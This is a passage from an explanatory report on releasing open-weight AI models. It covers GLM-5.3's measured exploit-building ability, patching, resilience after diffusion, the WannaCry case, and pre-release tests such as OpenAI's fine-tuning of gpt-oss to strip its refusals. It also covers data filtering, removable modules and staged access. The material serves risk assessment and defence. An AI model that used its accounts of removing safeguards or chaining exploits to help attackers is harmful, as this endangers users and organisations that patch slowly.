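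|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym), figures from Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench), figures from Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, figures from Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Simulated attacks with several stages, figures from Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 scenarios in a similar test |

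eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported the first two rows, which compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was level with it at finding flaws but well behind at building exploits.

The third row is the most relevant to the length of the buffer because it compares GLM-5.3 with the model that Anthropic restricted in April. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the test used flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second row uses a different scoring method, so its percentages can't be compared directly with these.

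Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 a random sample of 100 tasks from an internal benchmark. The model took full control of the target program in 4% of them, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in none. In a session with human researchers, it found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Their involvement makes it harder to tell how much a less skilled person could have achieved with the model.

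Other testers broadly agree with Anthropic about GLM-5.3's ability. Their agreement matters because Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, and its findings make its decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released until then. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the American frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI had found the same lag for GLM-5.2 in July. Epoch AI's October estimate was longer, at six to seven months.

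The Straits Times also reported tests by Irregular, an AI security company, in which GLM-5.3 moved through simulated networks and coordinated its work across several machines. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra's nine out of ten came from a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 remained well behind on long attacks. The buffer may therefore have ended for building individual exploits but not for complicated operations.

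Anthropic and Irregular both found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were too weak to prevent much misuse.

GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than the largest open models. It has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, or about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. A 4-bit version would fit on two H200 chips costing about $64,000, by the same method that gave twelve chips and $384,000 for Kimi K3. Both a small criminal group and a hospital could afford the two chips.

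Fasano and colleagues accept that these abilities can also help people secure their systems. The organisations in Glasswing had had access to a tool with them for months. The release of GLM-5.3 ended that head start, but it may also have been the first such tool available to defenders outside the programme, such as volunteer maintainers.

### Fixes that help attackers

Glasswing's success at finding flaws created a further problem. Attackers can learn from published fixes, as the Firefox exploits showed, so publishing ten thousand fixes also gives them that many hints.

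In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit for one type of processor. The work took eight hours, cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and required 20 minutes of a person's attention. An organisation that takes a month to install updates would have been exposed for more than four weeks after the exploit was ready.

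Defenders should therefore count their work as finished when a fix is installed, not when it is published. The two are almost the same for someone whose browser updates itself overnight, but for a factory that can only stop its machines once a year, a published fix may increase the danger until the next stop. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws. Glasswing could reduce the number of unknown flaws and still leave organisations that are slow to patch worse off for a while.

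Software makers can reduce this problem by making updates automatic and by keeping the details of a fix private until most users have it. Keeping those details private is difficult in open-source projects, where anyone can read every change to the code. Leaving the flaws unfixed would not be safer, since a model like GLM-5.3 can find some of them without a hint.

### Looking for evidence of harm

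The results for GLM-5.3 come from controlled tests. A real attacker must also choose a target, get in, stay unnoticed and profit. A model that builds exploits may help with several of these problems, but it doesn't automatically solve them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime, and expects the larger change to come from people who run teams of hacking agents on their own hardware and check on them only occasionally.

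Such attacks would be hard to trace to a particular model. Saxe cites two cases in which Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude, one of them an espionage campaign. Anthropic could study what they did because their requests passed through its servers. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, investigators would have had to infer its role from traces on the victims' computers.

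The absence of publicly attributed attacks would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had used GLM-5.3 to cause harm. Suppose investigators can publicly link one in twenty AI-assisted attacks to the model used. After ten attacks, there is still a 60% chance that none has been publicly linked to a model. After 100, that chance is below 1%. A lack of attributed attacks is thus better evidence against a large wave of attacks than against a few serious ones, and it becomes more informative as time passes.

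Testing Chmura's prediction is another way to look for harm, because security companies can count attacks on known flaws without knowing which tools the attackers used. A rise in these attacks would show that organisations were installing fixes too slowly for the new conditions. GLM-5.3's contribution to the rise would still be unclear, because attackers also use hosted models and many managed without AI before.

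An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should concentrate on securing their own and private companies' systems. Toner would agree that most of the work lies in securing systems. But trying to keep models from bad actors can still give defenders time, even if it eventually fails. By Commey's formula, having five months instead of two weeks raises a fast defence's chance of success from 9% to 55%.

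Defenders and adversaries also keep competing after the weights are public, because both need time to put a new model to use. Commey tested delays of up to nine months for each side with the standard values. Immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first window only when defenders learned to use the model sooner than adversaries did. A bank with its own security team may manage that, but a town council that shares one technician with its neighbours probably won't, and will depend on someone else having fixed its software before the model came out.

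## What resilience can and cannot repair after diffusion

Once a capability is public, people can still reduce the harm it does by protecting likely targets. Some researchers think this work deserves more effort than trying to control who has the models, because they expect the models to spread anyway.

### The case for resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling cost of training. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. Governments can't supervise ever smaller developers, and Bernardi and colleagues don't think they should. They argue that society also has to adapt, which means assuming a given level of diffusion and reducing the harm that follows.

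Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. They describe three kinds of measure the company can take, none of which requires control over the model. The first is avoidance, such as making employees' contact details harder to find so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. The second is defence, such as training staff to recognise deceptive emails and letting only a few employees open sensitive files. The third is remedy, such as planting false documents among the real ones so that anyone who buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

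Toner reaches a similar conclusion from the same fall in costs. She adds that local governments, companies and individuals can start strengthening defences now, so success doesn't depend on a single feat of international coordination. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to stop the spread of AI can make society weaker. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their weights secure, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat it, and by then people may have neglected other defences. They would treat the release or theft of a model's weights as a shock that society should be able to absorb. They also doubt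 that safeguards inside a model can be the main defence against misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter or a browser can still block the fraud.

Most of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would be useful however AI develops. They put promoting open releases in a separate group, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue the measures in this group cautiously and be ready to change course, though changing course can only affect future releases.

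### The missing correction

That limit is the basis of an objection to relying on resilience:

1. Defenders can't fully test their defences until a capability is widespread.
2. Some of those defences will fail.
3. Nobody can take the capability back.
4. So when a defence fails, people can't correct the mistake by withdrawing the capability, although that is when they would most want to.

In discussing how quickly society can respond, Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks could cause permanent damage if a path to harm goes unchecked even temporarily.

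Defenders can learn a lot before a capability spreads. They can attack their own systems with the best closed models, rehearse an emergency, or send test orders to a DNA synthesis company to see whether it notices a dangerous sequence. But they can't reproduce thousands of attackers who each try something different, or easily find every organisation that ignored good advice, so testing in advance reveals only part of what can go wrong.

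Some defences will almost certainly fail, but this matters less if there are others behind them. Suppose an attack has to get past three independent defences that each stop 90% of attempts. On average, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through, but after 1,000 attempts there is still a 63% chance that at least one has. Real defences also tend to fail together, for instance because the same overworked technician maintains all of them. Adding layers can make failures rare, but it is still necessary to ask whether society could withstand one.

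The history of takedowns leaves little hope of removing every copy of a famous model. But the ability to withdraw a model is useful only while nobody can get an equally good one elsewhere, so losing it matters most when the developer is well ahead of its rivals. Even then, people can correct a mistake in other ways, by fixing weaknesses in the targets, tightening the screening of orders and holding back the next model.

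How much the missing correction matters depends on whether defenders can repair their defences faster than harm accumulates. Suppose a newly published model does 10 units of harm a month, and repairs would halve that rate every three months if attackers did not improve. But attackers get better at using the model, which raises the rate. After *t* months the rate is 10e^(−(*k* − *g*)*t*), where *k* is the monthly rate of repair, here about 0.23, and *g* is the monthly rate at which attackers improve. If *k* is larger than *g*, the total harm over all time is 10/(*k* − *g*).

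| How fast harm would double without repairs | Total harm with no recall | Total harm if a recall ends it after one month |
|---|---|---|
| It would not grow | 43 | 9 |
| Every six months | 87 | 9 |
| Every four months | 173 | 10 |
| Every three months | no limit | 10 |

A recall is worth far more when attackers improve almost as fast as defenders do. In the last row, both improve at the same rate, and the harm continues at 10 a month indefinitely. This is too pessimistic for a real model, since people eventually run out of new uses for it. But repairs may also slow down, because the last targets to get protection are often the hardest to reach. The calculation treats harm as a stream of separate losses, so it doesn't apply to a single disaster.

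### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the NSA, shows both a failure of defence and a recovery. The agency had known about the flaw in Windows for more than five years and kept it secret for its own use. When it learned that somebody might have stolen the exploit, it warned Microsoft, which published a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers (many investigators suspect North Korea) launched WannaCry, which used the exploit to spread between computers, locking people's files and demanding a ransom.

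Users of current versions of Windows therefore had 59 days to install a free fix that removed the flaw. Few defences against future AI capabilities are likely to be as good or as easy to distribute.

England's National Health Service (NHS) was still badly prepared. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that NHS Digital, which supported the service's computer systems, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the fix. It could not force them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed.

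WannaCry infected 595 GP practices and locked 34 trusts out of some of their devices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, for example after shutting down their own email as a precaution. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The infected organisations had neither installed the fix nor managed their firewalls properly. According to NHS Digital, they could have protected themselves even without the fix by managing their firewalls.

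The recovery was fairly quick. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher activated a kill switch by registering a web address that WannaCry tried to contact before it locked a computer. The next day Microsoft released emergency fixes for older versions of Windows. Staff worked through the weekend, and by 16 May only two hospitals were still diverting patients.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital activity in the week of the attack with a normal baseline. It found no significant difference in total activity across all trusts, though infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. The service as a whole seems to have coped, probably in part because most hospitals could keep working. But totals can hide harm to individual patients whose treatment was delayed.

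Some of this was luck, because the attackers could have left out the kill-switch, as the makers of EternalRocks did. EternalRocks spread using seven NSA tools, including EternalBlue, but did not lock anyone's files. Microsoft's fix was still not installed everywhere on 27 June, 15 weeks after its release, when the NotPetya attack used EternalBlue again. Millions of computers remained vulnerable in late 2018. Nobody could withdraw the exploit, so each computer stayed exposed until its owner protected it.

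Over a longer period the record is more encouraging. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically and paying people who reported flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Their example is good evidence that software defences can improve after they fail, at least when each failure leaves people able to try again.

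### Cyberattacks and pandemics compared

Resilience is more likely to work when harm comes slowly, defences come quickly, people notice failures early and society can bear them. Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics differ on most of these points.

| Property | Cyberattack | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Hours or days for a program like WannaCry. | Weeks or months, but every infected person may infect others. |
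| Speed of defence | A fix may take days to write and years to reach every machine. | Masks help at once if someone has stockpiled them. A new vaccine takes about a year at record speed, and longer to reach most people. |
| Detectability | Ransomware announces itself, but spies can go unnoticed for years. | Early cases can look like an ordinary illness, and the source may never be known. |
| Can society bear one failure? | Usually, though a long power cut across a whole country could kill many people. | Perhaps not, because one release could reach every country. |

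A pandemic's slow start gives defenders less time than it seems to. If infections double every week, 100 become about 100,000 in ten weeks and 100 million in twenty. Real outbreaks slow when people stay at home or become immune, but a vaccine that arrives after eleven months, as the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine did, still comes too late for many people.

Open weights make both cyberattacks and biological attacks harder to detect early. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity, there is typically no way to know that somebody is planning a biological attack with a model on their own computer. Investigators may learn of the plan only from the attack itself. Banks can learn from a cyberattack and health agencies from a pandemic, but a bank can also restore its files from a backup, while the deaths from a pandemic are permanent.

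In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei disputed an open letter in which technology companies argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that attackers may have a strong advantage in biology. He thinks capable enough models may let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He expects defence to take several years in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. He presents the attackers' advantage as a possibility to test before release, not as an established finding.

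The strongest reply is in the essay Kapoor and Narayanan had published two months earlier. They point out that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge as well as information. Governments can act now by improving the screening of DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. If that works, vaccine development is the wrong measure of how fast defenders can move, because better screening would stop the attack before anyone needed a vaccine. Defenders can also test many of these safeguards before a dangerous model spreads.

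The disagreement is therefore about whether a lack of materials or skill will keep stopping people. Amodei's worry depends on materials being easy to get and a model being able to supply most of the skill. The trial with 153 novices gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan, but only for beginners using mid-2025 models. Screening can also fail, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

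Testing before release, which Amodei favours, would answer part of this question. It can show how much a model helps someone make a virus, but not whether every DNA company would refuse that person's order or how soon a health agency would spot an outbreak. On present evidence, the reply is a strong reason to improve screening at once, but a weaker reason to publish a model that could supply the missing skill, because society might not get a second chance if screening failed.

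### Where resilience and restraint compete

Many advocates of resilience accept some restraint in releasing models. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies widen access to their frontier systems in stages, so that society has more time to adapt. Toner supports short delays for the same reason, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Good defences can in turn shorten the delay a developer needs.

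They compete most directly over access. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need a capable model to find flaws before attackers do, and a developer that restricts the model to large partners leaves them without it. Secrecy can also keep defenders from fixing flaws. While the NSA kept its EternalBlue exploit secret, Microsoft couldn't fix the flaw it used, and Windows users remained exposed to anyone else who found that flaw.

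Restraint can also draw political effort away from resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions appeal to governments because the executive alone can impose them on a few companies. Building resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and many organisations to change what they do. A government might restrict a model, announce that it has dealt with the danger and leave its hospitals as unprepared as before.

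The opposite mistake is to publish a model relying on defences that nobody has built. A developer may gain customers and influence from a release, while schools and hospitals pay for the extra protection. In 2017 the NHS had good advice and a free fix, but it did not install the fix everywhere. A developer that cites resilience as a reason to publish should therefore be able to show that protection is already installed, not just planned.

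Withholding a model probably hurts defenders less in biology than in computer security. A model that is good at finding software flaws is a tool defenders could use directly on their own systems. Biologists working on treatments may also need a capable model, but a developer can give them access without publishing the weights. Stockpiling masks doesn't require the weights, and DNA companies can screen orders with other software. A failure of resilience against a pandemic would also be much harder to repair than one in computer security.

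## Testing and changing a model before its weights are released

Before launching a hosted model, a developer tests it roughly as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. If somebody later gets dangerous help from the model, the developer can change it. A developer that plans to publish weights has the harder task of judging what other people could make of the model afterwards, with further training, better tools and as many attempts as they like. Tse and colleagues call this the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible.

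Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use the weights into four groups: ordinary users who run what others have published, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. An open release reaches all four groups at once, whereas a hosted service can exclude some users. Tse and colleagues therefore think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one.

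People who have a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, so a test that only sends prompts, such as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, gives only a lower bound on what the model could help an attacker do. Testers learn more if they alter the weights as an attacker would, but they can still miss capabilities that other methods would reveal.

### One base model, two releases

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and the result is called the base model. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, write working code and carry out long tasks. Post-training can continue long after pretraining ends.

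Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and, 59 days later, announced GLM-5.3. On the new model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, the company gives scores for both models and says that they share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

| Test, with figures from Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions, with tools (HLE) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| Finding known software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
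| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 3.0) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Exploits built within six hours (ExploitGym) | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |

Post-training helped most on the tasks GLM-5.2 had rarely completed. The gap between the two models is large, though the comparison is imperfect because the page gives the exploit test settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had the base model and chose the training itself, yet it admits that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

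This limits what an assessment made in June could show. Suppose a reviewer had considered a model safe to publish if it built fewer than 10% of the exploits. GLM-5.2 would have passed, since it built 4.5%, but two more months of work on the same base produced a result of 15%. A developer that sets such a limit has to leave room for later improvements.

Outsiders might not have managed the same improvement, because they could download GLM-5.2 but didn't have Z.ai's training data, software or staff. The model is also expensive to work with. Hugging Face lists GLM-5.3 at 753 billion weights, more than twice the 320 billion given in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At that size, a 4-bit copy would need about four H200 chips costing $128,000 in total, rather than two costing $64,000. The model's Hugging Face page shows 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones, which suggests that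 few people retrain a model of this size, although anyone who does so privately won't appear there.

Whether outsiders could have improved GLM-5.2 hardly mattered, because Z.ai published the improved model itself. It would matter much more for a model well ahead of all other open models, because someone who improved it privately could gain an ability that nobody else had.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the post-training methods, the tools or the form of release. This is sensible advice for a developer's own new versions, but a developer has no way of knowing when someone else has modified weights it has already released.

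### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to do what an outside attacker might do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could do a lot of extra post-training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

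OpenAI researchers made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to search the web as it worked. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

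According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could raise the model's capabilities to the level its safety policy calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

To assess the danger level, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a skilled person could get out of a closed model. To assess the effect on open models, they compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

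The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web search. It was still far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the tests, some other open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss.

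The extra training improved hacking ability even less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field.

Most of the model's hacking failures came from general weaknesses. It managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on a promising approach. It had already had a lot of general training, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that some extra practice on puzzles made little difference. But a later developer with better general training may be able to fix these weaknesses. Z.ai reported gains in hacking alongside large gains on other long tasks. A test that adds only hacking practice could miss improvements that come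 from better general training.

The study reports several limits on what it could rule out. The training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were basic, and other researchers had found that having several copies of a model divide up the work can improve results. Further pretraining might have added knowledge that post-training couldn't, especially if an attacker put back the documents OpenAI had removed. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and some had margins of error several points wide.

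Wallace and colleagues also did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. The finding that gpt-oss added little is therefore somewhat stronger than the scores suggest, but the finding that it stayed below High depends more on whether OpenAI had found the best methods.

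### Leaving knowledge out

Developers can also try to limit the dangerous knowledge an attacker could extract from a model. A refusal only stops a model from using knowledge it has, whereas an attacker would have to teach the model a subject it never learned.

OpenAI had tried this in a limited way with gpt-oss, filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining text and cutting several other biology collections by about half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The two did about equally well on biology, which suggests that halving the material doesn't achieve much.

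O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more thoroughly. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. One filter removed every document containing at least two suspicious terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, a gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

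The test used questions about biology that are safe to ask but related to dangerous work. When the questions came without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, and withstood the training for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after pretraining.

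That attack was longer than those earlier researchers had tried, but it took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend at least ten thousand times as much. A larger model costs more to retrain, but it may also be better at learning from whatever an attacker gives it. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can make relearning much harder, but not how hard relearning would be for a well-funded attacker with a frontier model.

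Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied with the question. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal handling of a subject made it harder for the models to use the abstract. But none of the combinations they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

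They point out that a person who can find the missing information with a search tool could read it without a model. This is a good answer for a single fact but less convincing for a long procedure, where a model might help the person understand the information and fit the pieces together. Many novices in the laboratory trial went wrong at that step.

The researchers also added false biology to the training text, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. It wasn't, and in many cases the filtered models did better on the dangerous questions afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

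Filtering training data is probably more useful against biological misuse than against hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in specialist papers that most users don't need. Hacking ability seems to come from general skill with code, as it did in Mythos Preview, and a developer can't remove all the code from the training data without ruining the model's ability to program.

### Modules that a developer can delete

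A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train separate models for these researchers and for everyone else, but this is extremely expensive at the frontier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose training one model with removable parts. Most of them work at the research company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

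The GRAM method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the general weights learn from it only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mainly in the module. A developer could delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. Anyone who stole the complete model would still get the module.

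Roland and colleagues measure how much knowledge is left by comparing the altered model with an ordinary one trained on everything. Let *L*(*s*) be the ordinary model's error on virology text after *s* steps of training, and *S* the total number of steps. If the altered model's error is *e*, its score is the value of *s* at which *L*(*s*) = *e*, divided by *S*. A score of 0.6 means the altered model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

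The test used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the subject from the start, and much better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject label. In that case, the GRAM model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, so it still knew a good deal about them, while the filtered model scored 0.85. The filter let unlabelled text through, whereas GRAM still directed much of what the model learned from that text into the right module. Real training data has many missing labels, so handling unlabelled text may be the method's most useful property.

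The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. Roland and colleagues add that the larger models still contained more knowledge of that subject than the smaller ones.

The attack in this study was small, using about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the missing ability. They also don't know how post-training would affect the separation between the modules and the rest of the model. That gap is serious because, as GLM-5.3 showed, much of a model's ability can appear during post-training. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

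### The measures AISI puts first

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) compares the measures a developer can take. Its ratings are the best guesses of the institute's safeguards researchers, who expect new research could change them. They name two measures as among the most important: filtering the training data, to reduce the risk, and full-access audits, to measure it. In a full-access audit, the testers get the weights and can alter them, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss.

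| Measure | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keeps the model from learning a subject | Filters make mistakes, and users can supply the missing information |
| Tamper-resistant post-training | Tries to make safeguards survive retraining | Attackers can still undo current versions easily |
| Content filters supplied with the model | Prevent accidents and stop unskilled users | Anyone can switch them off |
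| Hidden marks in the weights | Help investigators trace a copy to its source | People can get round them with some effort |
| Full-access audits | Estimate the worst that others could do | They measure the risk but don't reduce it |

The institute has an interest in the first choice, because several of its researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The choice still seems reasonable for biology, where filtering has lasted longer under attack than the alternatives. For hacking, audits may matter more, since nobody has shown that a developer can filter out the ability and keep the model good at programming. The two measures also depend on each other, because a developer can't tell whether its filter worked until somebody tries to put the knowledge back.

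### What a passed test licenses

Testers can prove that a model is dangerous by making it do something dangerous, but failing to do so doesn't prove that it's safe, because somebody else may succeed. Zhang reports that David Krueger made this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state programme of moderate means develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clear answers at the next level might soon be impossible. Because Anthropic hosts Opus 4.6 rather than releasing its weights, it can still add protection.

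The problem is worse for an open model because many more people will try to improve it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each serious attempt to improve a model has a 3% chance of making it dangerous, independently of the others. If a developer makes 20 attempts, there is a 54% chance that all of them fail. If 100 outside teams then make one attempt each, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and that team can share the result. Real attempts aren't independent, since many teams would try the same things. Even so, a developer can honestly pass a careful test and still be wrong about what will happen after release.

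A passed test supports a limited claim if the developer states the limits. For gpt-oss, the claim is that in August 2025 a team with OpenAI's training methods, simulating an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, did not raise the larger model to High in biology or hacking. The claim is limited to that model, attacker, level of danger and date. Zhang wants developers to define the attacker's profile before the test, so that they can't choose a convenient one afterwards.

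The claim that gpt-oss was below High becomes less reliable over time, because training methods and tools improve and more people learn to use them. OpenAI also claimed that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do. That claim compared it with the models of August 2025, so later progress doesn't affect it. As stronger open models appear, attackers also have less reason to work on gpt-oss. A developer whose model is far ahead of other open models can't count on attackers losing interest in it, so before publishing the weights it needs to allow for more improvement in training methods and tools.

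## Staged access and written conditions for release

After testing a model, a developer can widen access in steps before publishing the weights, and stop if it learns something alarming. Most plans of this kind draw on the ideas of two researchers, as Toh and Jain recount. In 2022 Toby Shevlane described "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules, watch for misuse and cut people off. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient, running from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights to fully open. Each step toward openness leaves the developer with less control.

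The table shows one way to divide a release into steps, with an example of a result that should stop the developer from taking the next one.

| Step | What the developer can learn | What should stop the next step | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What the model can do without refusals and with extra training | The altered model reaches a level of danger defined in advance | Stop using the model |
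| Trusted testers | What outside experts find that staff missed | Testers find serious flaws in common software that nobody has fixed yet | End the testers' access |
| Hosted access | What the public tries to do with the model | Only the provider's filters are preventing serious misuse | Withdraw the service |
| Restricted weights | What approved users can make of the weights on their own machines | A user makes the model dangerous, or a copy leaks | Delete every approved copy, if none has leaked |
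| Public weights | What everyone else makes of them | There is no next step | Impossible once copies have spread |

A period of hosted access without incidents can be misleading about whether a model's weights are safe to release. If a provider's filters block hundreds of attempts a day to write malware, the hosted service may be safe, but those attempts are a reason to withhold the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the provider's filters.

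A restricted release of model weights can be reversed only while every holder keeps them secure. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, and it was on BitTorrent a week later. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 holders and over 99% with 500. A developer that wants to be able to reverse a release has to keep the number of holders small or have them work on machines it controls.

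Extra steps help most when they test for different things. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and each of three steps has an independent 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists. A model that passes all three then has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. But if the danger only appears after retraining and none of the steps includes retraining, the chance stays at 20%.

### GPT-2, 2019

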